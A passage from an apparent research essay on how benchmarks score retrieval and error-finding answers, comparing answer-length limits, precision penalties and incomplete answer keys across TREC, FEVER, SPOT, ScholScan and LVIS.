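The measure is weak when a response is much longer than its allowance. For a question with three vital facts, a long response might contain all three but be ten times as long as its allowance, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.1. A concise response might stay within its allowance but contain only two of the facts.

| β | Long response, all three facts | Concise response, two of three | Length at which a response with every vital fact falls to 0.5 |
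|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 27 times the allowance |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 11 times the allowance |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 3 times the allowance |

At β = 5, the long response scores higher, although a reader would have to go through 3,000 characters to find three facts. The concise response scores higher when β is below about 4.2.

The measure can also reward non-vital facts, although Voorhees intended them to be neutral. If the long response adds a non-vital fact in 60 characters, its allowance grows by 100 characters and its score rises from 0.74 to 0.80. A system that has already exceeded its allowance therefore benefits from adding any short fact that might be on the list.

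### A baseline that beat almost every system

TREC adopted the measure for 50 definition questions in 2003, again with β = 5. The technology company BBN entered three runs. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a system that extracted phrases about the person or thing in question, ranked them, and removed repetitions. They also submitted a much simpler baseline, which NIST assessed in the same way.

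The baseline searched for the 1,000 most relevant documents and copied out the sentences that mentioned the subject. It skipped a sentence if more than 70% of its words had already appeared in the answer, and it stopped at about 4,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Xu and colleagues set the length limit that high because the score favored recall.

The baseline scored 0.49 and beat every submitted run except BBN's own three, which scored between 0.52 and 0.56. The median was 0.19, according to *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin, 2004). Even BBN's lead over its baseline is uncertain, because its best run led by only 0.06. Voorhees reports in her *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that two runs in 2003 had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that one was better.

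Xu and colleagues suggest that either the systems were still immature or the long answers had "fooled" a score that weighted recall too heavily. Both could be true, but their figures support the second explanation. Perfect precision on every question would have raised their best run only from 0.555 to 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797, so they had little reason to shorten their answers.

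BBN's best run averaged 2,059 characters per answer. Hildebrandt and colleagues' run averaged 620 and scored 0.309, which placed their group eighth of 25. Their system returned about 100 characters around each fact to make the fragments easier to read. That is roughly the length allowed for each correct fact, so precision is close to the share of fragments that are correct. Ten such fragments with four correct facts would have a precision of about 0.4.

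Hildebrandt and colleagues also object to the distinction between vital and other facts. For the eye care company Bausch & Lomb, the assessor marked its presence in 50 countries as vital but not its headquarters in Rochester, New York. A response with every non-vital fact and no vital ones would score zero, although it could be useful.

TREC lowered β to 3 in 2004. Voorhees describes the method as identical to the previous year's, but the formula in her overview has the new value. With this change, the concise response in the earlier example scores higher than the long one. The penalty for length is still fairly small. A response five times as long as its allowance, with half of the vital facts, scores 0.43 at β = 3, about the same as a concise response with 40% of them.

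The best scores were 0.460 in 2004 and 0.248 in 2005. They are not comparable with the 2003 scores because systems now had to give facts that earlier questions about the same subject had not covered, and the 2005 subjects included events. Neither year's overview includes a sentence-copying baseline, so it is hard to say how much the lower β helped.

Answers written by a person did not score much better. Voorhees and Dang's *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* describes a run in which someone at the University of Maryland wrote down the facts he thought were interesting. The run scored 0.299, with an average precision of 0.482 and an average recall of 0.296. At that recall, perfect precision would have raised the score only to about 0.32.

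The person's low precision is more surprising, since he selected facts by hand. Some of his answers repeated information from earlier questions, which the rules excluded. Voorhees and Dang also suggest that people disagree about which facts are interesting. If so, the score counted some accurate information as surplus text because the assessor had not listed it.

### Counting characters or words

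When the key marks exact stretches of a text, a benchmark can measure surplus text directly. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, tested ways of getting models to mark names, grammatical mistakes and translation errors. They scored the models by character:

precision = correctly marked characters / all marked characters,

recall = correctly marked characters / all characters in the key.

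They combined precision and recall into an F1 score. In the stricter version, a character counts as correct only if the model also assigns the right category, such as a major or minor translation error.

Word-level scores also penalize surplus text without forbidding it. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 100-character text with two relevant spans of 45 characters each, separated by ten irrelevant characters. A model that marks the whole text has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1. A rule requiring exact boundaries would give it zero for this small mistake.

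If a model marks everything, its recall is 1 and its precision is the share s of the text that the key covers. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2s / (1 + s).

This is also the highest average score possible from blind guessing. A model that marks a random fraction f of the text has precision of about s and recall of about f, so marking more text always raises its expected score.

| Share of the text in the key | F1 for marking everything | F1 for marking exactly half of the key |
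|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 76% | 0.86 | 0.67 |

A model that marks the whole text scores close to zero when the answer key covers 5% of it, but when the key covers 60%, it outscores a model that marks half of the relevant text and nothing else. Coverage can vary this much within one benchmark. Recski and colleagues asked annotators to mark the parts of research papers that answered a query. For one query about parsing algorithms, the annotators marked 2% of one passage and 76% of another.

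Passages without any relevant text lower the score for marking everything. Of the 100 passages in the test set, 53 had none. If all 100 were equally long and the answer key marked 60% of the words in each relevant one, it would mark 28% of all words, and marking everything would score 0.44 instead of 0.75. The real share is probably lower, because relevant text made up 11.7% of the characters in the automatically labeled training data. At that share, marking everything would score 0.21, while every system tested scored at least 0.30.

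Systems with similar F1 scores can still behave very differently. Recski and colleagues gave Mistral Small two prompts, one of which encouraged it to select whole paragraphs.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| Mistral Small, paragraph prompt | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |
| Recski and colleagues' own model | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |

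The two prompts have almost the same F1, but the paragraph prompt returns much more of the relevant text, along with more irrelevant text. With that prompt, Mistral left only 35 of the 100 passages unmarked, while Recski and colleagues' own model left 60.

The penalty for surplus text is also weak when scores are low. As with summaries, extra text raises F1 if the correct share of it exceeds half the current F1. In Semin and colleagues' test on translation errors, Gemma-4-31B-IT scored 14.2% when it tagged errors in a copy of the text. At that level, marking more text raises the score if more than 7.1% of the added characters are correct.

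For planted errors, the key usually covers little of the paper. The six key passages for the collusion paper total about 200 words, roughly 2% of a 9,000-word paper, so a model that marked everything would score about 0.04. But if the six passages were equally long, a model that quoted only the altered formula would find one-sixth of the key and score 0.29. FLAWS counts that answer as a complete success.

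### When the key misses real errors

Precision has a more serious problem in error finding, because it is fair only if the key is complete.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduce SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 known errors. They collected the errors from withdrawal notices and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticize published papers, and kept only those that the original authors had acknowledged. Of the 91 errors, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The answer key lists only one error for all but seven of the papers.

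The models had to list every error they could find, with its location and a description. A report counted as correct if its location matched the key and GPT-4.1 judged that it described the same error. Every other report counted as a false alarm.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with a precision of 6.1% and a recall of 21.1%, averaged over eight runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, 10.1%, and a precision of 3.1%. These figures imply that o3 made about 315 reports per run, or nearly four per paper, of which about 19 matched the key. Even if those reports had included all 91 errors in the key, its precision would have been only 29%. Precision on SPOT is therefore low partly because the key contains so few errors.

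Son and colleagues consider it possible but highly unlikely that a model would find a real error they had not listed. Their evidence comes from case studies of withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science, in which experts checked the reports from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the reports were plainly wrong. For example, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one was for the acid before mixing and the other was for the final mixture.

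The experts found one real error that was missing from the key. Gemini had flagged a paper that gave a material's surface area in square centimeters per gram instead of square meters, which made it 10,000 times too small. SPOT's scoring counts this correct detection as a false alarm, just like o3's misreading of the concentrations.

One such case in a few papers does not show that the key is badly incomplete. But the assumption becomes less safe as models improve. Most systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested in 2026 had false-positive rates below 10%. Suppose one of these systems makes ten definite complaints about a SPOT paper, and nine are correct, including the one listed error. Its true precision is 90%, but its SPOT precision is 10%. If it found more real errors, its SPOT precision would fall further.

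Son and colleagues advise readers who doubt that the key is complete to rely on recall instead. Recall doesn't penalize real findings that are missing from the key, but it again rewards a model for reporting everything.

### Harsher penalties in 2026

*SciReview* (2026) applies five scoring methods to the same task. Experts wrote the research texts, and a specialist inserted a few serious conceptual errors into each. GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, at 62%. When a single false positive disqualified the whole run, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

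If GPT-5.4's runs without false positives had about average recall, they made up about a sixth of its runs. For Gemini, the share would be at least 70%, since its recall was no higher than GPT-5.4's. Experts also rated Gemini's reviews highest for overall quality. This supports penalizing false positives, because ranking by recall alone would have put GPT-5.4 first.

However, a zero-tolerance rule is very sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If the key omits a real error, the most thorough model could report that error and lose all its credit. This risk is probably smaller when experts wrote the texts and a specialist then checked them closely enough to alter them than it is with ordinary published papers.

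*Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) uses a more gradual penalty in ScholScan, a benchmark of 1,800 questions about 715 scientific papers. In a typical question, the model must assess the methods section for measurement problems. The model gets no credit unless it finds the target error. If it does, its score also depends on its reasoning, the evidence it cites, and how many unrelated errors it reports.

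The charge for surplus evidence starts from F1. If the model cites n passages, the key has r, and m are in both, then

evidence score = 2m / (n + r) − 0.8 × ((n − m) / n)²,

with a minimum of zero. With three passages in the key, a model that cites those three and three others scores 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. If it cites twelve or more, it scores zero even if all three correct passages are among them. Returning everything therefore earns nothing unless the key covers more than about a quarter of the candidate passages. At 5% it would score zero, and at 60% it would score 0.62, compared with 0.75 under F1.

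For unrelated errors, the score includes a factor that falls slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Unrelated errors reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

In practice, this penalty is close to a soft limit of three reported errors. If a model has narrowed the target to three candidates, listing all three lowers its score only a little, but adding a fourth lowers it much more.

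Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 30.3 out of 100 when it read the papers as plain text, followed by GPT-5 with 22.5. Li and colleagues report that most answers that scored zero either found no error or missed the target while reporting hallucinated errors. They found that stronger models were more prone to hallucinating errors.

Some of those reports may have been correct. Li and colleagues drew some of their questions from papers rejected by the machine-learning conference ICLR, using errors that the reviewers had pointed out. Rejected papers are especially likely to have several flaws. Limiting each question to one category of error helps, but a paper can easily have two measurement problems when the key lists only one.

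### Checking the surplus findings

A benchmark can penalize unmatched answers more fairly if someone checks whether they are wrong. TREC's definition questions did this to some extent, because the assessors drew up their lists of facts after reading all the responses. A fact that nobody had thought of in advance could still enter the key if a system returned it. This only helps the systems in the original evaluation, though, because a model tested years later could return a correct fact that no earlier system had found, and it would count as surplus under the old key.

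Zubeldia and colleagues measured detection on copies of the papers with planted errors, and false alarms on clean copies. Each of their collections had 45 altered copies and 15 clean ones. Three models from different companies voted on whether a review had found each planted error. For the clean copies, GPT-4.1 picked out the definite complaints and sorted them into citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues, so that each could be checked by a suitable method.

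When a reviewer complained about numbers, GPT-4.1 turned the complaint into a specific calculation, a second call to the model confirmed that the numbers appeared in the paper, and a program ran the calculation. A correct complaint about a flaw in the original paper therefore did not count against the reviewer, even though no answer key listed the flaw.

This method works best for complaints that a program can check. Deciding whether an experiment used an unfair comparison takes judgment and much of the expertise that the benchmark is testing. The work also grows with the number of findings. The five models in FLAWS returned about 21,500 excerpts, so checking them all would be a large project. Checking a sample, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with their 15 clean copies, would be enough to estimate each model's rate of false alarms.

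### Why limits suit an incomplete key

A limit makes such checks unnecessary. Suppose a model's answer lists the planted error in a paper and four other flaws that are real but missing from the key. The table shows how different rules would treat this answer.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at k = 10, as in FLAWS | 1 |
| Precision, as in SPOT | 0.20 |
| ScholScan's factor for unrelated errors | 0.15 |
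| Disqualification for any finding outside the key | 0 |

The results would be the same if the model had invented all four flaws. The three rules that penalize surplus findings therefore lower the score of a thorough reviewer as well as a careless one. Under a limit, a surplus finding, real or invented, takes up a slot and affects the score only if it pushes the planted error off the list.

This is the best argument for limits in error finding. A limit doesn't penalize the careless model for invented flaws either, but a limit of ten answers allows at most nine of them per paper.

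## What the limits cost in measuring ability

Limits stop a model from scoring well just by submitting a lot of text, but they can also hide some of what it can find. How much they hide depends on the documents, the answer key and how the scoring program treats answers that break the rules.

### The ceiling on recall

Suppose a document has R correct passages, a model has k slots, and each excerpt can match only one passage. If R is larger than k, then

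recall ≤ k / R.

The questions in the 2006 TREC Genomics Track had about 133 key passages each, so a limit of ten passages per question would have capped recall at about 7.5%. A system able to find 12 passages and one able to find 100 could then have received the same score. The track avoided this by allowing 1,000 passages per question.

Dividing the number of hits by the smaller of k and R makes such scores easier to read. If the key has 125 passages, a model with eight hits in ten slots has a recall of only 6.4%, but it has 80% of the possible hits. Distinguishing a system that could find 12 passages from one that could find 100 still requires more slots.

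FLAWS has no such ceiling, because each paper has one planted error and one hit is enough. Fact-checking benchmarks can have one, because some claims need several sentences of evidence. In *FEVER* (2018), a system reads a claim and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. For the first two verdicts, the system must also return a complete evidence set, a group of sentences that together justify the verdict. Some claims have several such sets, and any one is enough.

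The organizers' scoring program, *fever scorer*, keeps the first five sentences that a system returns and discards the rest without penalty. Nie, Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks*, explain that the organizers chose five because that is enough to verify every claim in the test set. The limit therefore affects none of the test claims, though a claim that needed six sentences would be impossible to get right.

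Most claims need far fewer than five sentences. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that only 16.82% of claims required more than one sentence. A system can usually fill the other slots with guesses without penalty. The table shows the top four teams in the 2018 competition.

| Team | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Correct verdicts | FEVER score |
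|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 42.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.2% | 82.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| Athene | 23.6% | 85.2% | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| Papelo | 92.2% | 50.0% | 61.1% | 57.4% |

A system that always returns five sentences, one of them correct, has a precision of 20%. The second and third teams had precision close to that, so they probably filled most of their slots. Papelo's precision was much higher, but the FEVER score does not reward precision. Later researchers built the limit into their systems. *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking* (2021), for example, describes a system that selects at most five sentences to match the scorer.

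*FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor that adds tables, allows five sentences and 25 table cells. It also sets these limits high enough to fit the evidence for every claim in the development and test sets. It uses limits rather than a precision score because its annotators had probably not found all the valid evidence.

A single limit high enough for the most demanding item avoids capping scores but leaves the most room for guessing on the easiest items. A separate limit for each claim would fix that, but the system could then infer how many sentences to look for, much as it can infer the length of a key passage from the word limits in FLAWS.

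### Slots spent on real errors

Xi and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers so that fewer genuine mistakes would take up slots, but published papers still contain many. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and a second removed false alarms.

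The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The sample did not include ICML, the source of the FLAWS papers, but the 2025 averages for the other three venues were between 5.2 and 5.9.

The true number of mistakes per paper may be higher. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Correcting the average for both rates gives 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. The estimate is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

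Six or seven mistakes could fill most of a ten-slot list, but most of them are minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation. Under the FLAWS prompt, models are supposed to leave out minor issues. The checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake, one that could change a result or mislead a typical reader, in about 27% of the papers, and some of those mistakes would not be serious enough to get a paper rejected.

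How much these mistakes lower accuracy depends on k. Suppose 27% of papers have one serious flaw besides the planted error, and a perfect model lists both in random order. It succeeds on every paper when k is 2 or more. At k = 1, it puts the other flaw first in half of the affected papers, so its accuracy is about 86%. The models in FLAWS scored between 5% and 9% at k = 1, so these mistakes can explain only a small part of their failures.

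Debatable weaknesses probably use up more slots than outright mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore choices of experimental design, but most of Grok's misses on the collusion paper were about simplifications the original researchers had made. A strict reviewer could find ten such simplifications in many papers, which would leave no slot for the planted error.

After the competition, FEVER's organizers filled gaps in the answer key by having volunteers check evidence that the systems had returned but the key did not contain. The volunteers concentrated on claims that many systems had got wrong and on evidence from the better systems. The first 1,003 annotations covered 618 claims and added 308 evidence sets. They also showed that 87 claims labeled "not enough information" could be verified or refuted.

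For FLAWS, experts could check the passages that several models quote, such as the one that Gemini and Grok both ranked first for the collusion paper. If they confirmed that a passage contained a real flaw, the scoring program could skip it, counting it as neither a hit nor a miss and leaving its slot free. This would take much less work than checking all 21,500 excerpts.

Another option is to run a checker on the papers before planting any errors and drop those with a potentially substantive mistake. If ICML papers resemble the others, the benchmark would lose about a quarter of its papers. The remaining papers would still contain some flaws the checker missed.

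### Errors that need two passages

A short excerpt can show an incorrect sum, but not a contradiction between a table on page 4 and a sentence on page 12. Bianchi and colleagues list several such contradictions, including some between tables and text and some between assumptions. Similarly, a reader has to compare the altered formula in the collusion paper with the reported results to see the problem, and the 42-word limit for that paper is too short for an excerpt that includes both.

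The FLAWS prompt lets a model give several excerpts for one error, but every excerpt counts towards the limit of ten. A model that quotes both sides of each contradiction can therefore report only five errors instead of ten. Because one matching excerpt is enough for credit, quoting only one side is usually the better strategy, although the reviewer must then search for the other.

Scattered errors are also easier to locate by luck, since an excerpt from any of the affected places counts as correct. This may have changed which errors ended up in FLAWS. Of GPT 5's valid errors that spanned the introduction, methods and experiments, 3.2% passed the filters, compared with 15.7% of those confined to the literature review. Xi and colleagues examined some of the discarded errors and found that direct contradictions within the paper were one of the main reasons for removal. Gemini's errors show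 no clear pattern. About 35% of those spanning the introduction and methods passed, compared with 31% of those in the introduction alone and 47% of those in the experiments and results alone.

FEVER is stricter about scattered evidence. One claim to be verified is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A system must return both a sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and a sentence from another article about the county's population. It gets no credit for returning only one of them.

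Requiring both passages also makes it much harder to succeed by guessing. If the key contains two blocks of a 100-block paper, ten random blocks include at least one of them 19% of the time but both only 0.9% of the time.

An error-finding benchmark could adopt this rule by letting each slot hold one error with up to two short quotations. Ten slots with two 42-word quotations each would total 840 words, or about 9% of a 9,000-word paper. Five slots would keep the total at 420 words. The answer key would also have to record which passages belong together. The key for the collusion paper is a plain list of six passages, so a scoring program cannot determine which ones a reader needs to compare.

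### Obedience as a confound

When the limits are only instructions in a prompt, a score partly measures whether the model follows them, not just whether it finds errors. For the collusion paper, nine of the eleven published excerpts were longer than the apparent word limit. Overlong excerpts are more likely to match by chance, so a model can gain by ignoring the limit. If a program rejected overlong excerpts, a model that quoted the error every time could still score zero.

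In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) measured a similar problem with answer formats. They tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on FEVER, FEVEROUS and SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. The models had to reply with either a single letter or the exact name of a verdict, and any other reply was invalid.

Each pair consisted of two replies to the same claim, based on evidence from two search methods. On FEVEROUS, Llama gave at least one invalid reply in 14.0% of pairs when it had to answer with letters and 8.2% when it had to answer with names. Some of its failures therefore depended on the answer format rather than its ability to check facts.

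Chen and Li then rescored the saved replies with a program that accepted clear variants of the correct format, and their main estimates for FEVEROUS changed little. Evaluators could run the same check on other benchmarks by scoring every response under both a strict and a lenient reading of the rules. If the order of the models changes, how well the models follow the rules is affecting the ranking.

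FEVER discards every sentence a system returns after the fifth, which is fairly neutral. A system that returns eight sentences gains nothing from the last three and keeps its credit for the first five. But it has to put its best evidence first, because a necessary sentence in sixth place is not counted.

### What happens when a limit changes

The most direct way to measure how much a limit harms the measurement of ability is to change the limit and score the same task again. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) did this for object detection, a computer vision task in which a model draws boxes around the objects in a photograph and names each one. The score is the average precision for each class of object, averaged over all classes.

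The LVIS benchmark has 1,203 classes, compared with 80 in COCO, but it counted only 300 boxes per image to keep the evaluation manageable. The table shows how a standard detector scored under different limits.

| Boxes allowed per image | LVIS, all classes | LVIS, rare classes | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 37.4 |
| 300 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 25.0 | 16.8 | 37.5 |
| 5,000 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 37.5 |
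| 10,000 | 26.1 | 19.8 | 37.5 |

The limit made almost no difference on COCO, but on LVIS it excluded many correct boxes for rare classes, because detectors kept their most confident boxes and those tended to show common objects such as people.

The limit on boxes per image also created a way to game the score. Suppose an image can have only two boxes, and a detector is certain of two people and 80% sure of a bicycle. Listing both people scores 1 for people and 0 for bicycles, for an average of 0.5. Listing one person and the bicycle scores 0.5 for people and an expected 0.8 for bicycles, for an expected average of 0.65, despite dropping a box the detector was certain about. On LVIS, a similar reordering raised the score by 1.2 points without any change to the detector.

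The limit also distorted comparisons between methods. Five ways of training a detector differed by up to 2.4 points under the old limit. When Dave and colleagues replaced it with a limit of 10,000 boxes per class across the whole dataset, the differences shrank to at most 0.8 points. Larger networks kept most of their advantage. Some of the apparent progress on LVIS had therefore come from using the 300 boxes more effectively, not from recognizing objects better.

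The detectors in that study are now old, but text benchmarks could have the same problem. If a paper contains several kinds of error and the model can list only ten answers, common complaints about assumptions could fill the list and exclude a rarer finding about a proof. A benchmark that reports results by kind of error could set a separate limit for each kind.

Chen and Li's study includes a comparable experiment on text. They ranked the evidence for each claim with two search methods and cut it off at either 256 or 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model read this evidence, and the scoring program checked it from the beginning up to each benchmark's usual limit. The table shows the results with the stronger search method.

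| Benchmark | Evidence kept at 256 tokens | Evidence kept at 2,048 tokens | Qwen's score | Llama's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 5% | 44% | 19.9 → 33.6 | 18.2 → 29.8 |
| FEVER | 30% | 100% | 48.6 → 46.7 | 40.0 → 37.3 |
| SciFact | 65% | 100% | 48.3 → 47.4 | 43.6 → 42.8 |

As with LVIS and COCO, the same change of limit affected the benchmarks very differently. The effect was largest on FEVEROUS, where the short limit removed 95% of the evidence. On the other two, scores fell slightly under the looser limit, possibly because the extra text distracted the models.

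The limit also affected the comparison between the two search methods. On FEVEROUS, with both models, lowering the limit from 2,048 tokens to 256 cut the stronger method's lead by almost half, from about 7 points to about 4.

A looser limit can raise a score because the model gives better answers or because the scoring program receives more evidence. To separate these effects, Chen and Li combined saved answers from one condition with saved evidence from another. They measured how much the stronger method's evidence improved the score when the answers stayed fixed. On FEVEROUS, this improvement was larger at 2,048 tokens than at 256, by 3.8 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama. The additional evidence that reached the scoring program accounted for about half to four-fifths of the increase.

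The effect did not appear consistently on the other benchmarks, so the results did not meet the criterion Chen and Li had set in advance for a general effect. They also varied the amount of text instead of the number of answers. Their results are a good reason to test how a limit affects a benchmark, but they don't show what limit FLAWS should use.

### Setting and reporting limits

The number of slots should depend on how many excerpts a reviewer can check. If an editor has twenty minutes per submission and each excerpt takes four minutes to check, k = 5 is the most relevant score. Xi and colleagues report no checking times, but timing a few reviewers on a sample of excerpts would show which values of k are realistic. Some excerpts will take much longer than others, since checking a proof is usually harder than checking a sum.

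The scoring program should cut off anything beyond either limit, and the prompt should state this. The benchmark's makers should also publish how many excerpts each model returned and how many were too long, so that readers can see whether following the limits affected the scores.

Evaluations should report accuracy at every k, because the order of the models can change with depth. The same graph should show a chance baseline and any simple strategy that might beat it. In FEVER, for example, a third of the test claims have the verdict "not enough information", which requires no evidence, so a system that always gives this verdict scores 33.3%. Thorne and colleagues point this out, but the baseline in their results table is an earlier system that scored 27.5%. Nineteen teams beat that system, and four of them scored below 33.3%. Limiting the number of sentences cannot prevent this strategy,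 because the strategy returns no sentences. FEVEROUS prevents it by requiring evidence for all three verdicts.

Finally, each model should have a second run with looser limits. For FLAWS, the second prompt could allow twenty excerpts, and the program could score both the first ten and all twenty. Comparing the first ten with the original run would show whether the new prompt had changed the model's best choices, and comparing them with all twenty would show what the extra slots add.

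Some of the gain from allowing more excerpts would be luck. GPT 5 found 39.1% of the planted errors with up to ten excerpts. Suppose its ten excerpts covered ten of 100 equal blocks, and the key contained one block. Ten more blocks chosen at random would then raise its accuracy to about 46%. Only a score clearly above 46% would suggest that the limit of ten had hidden real ability.
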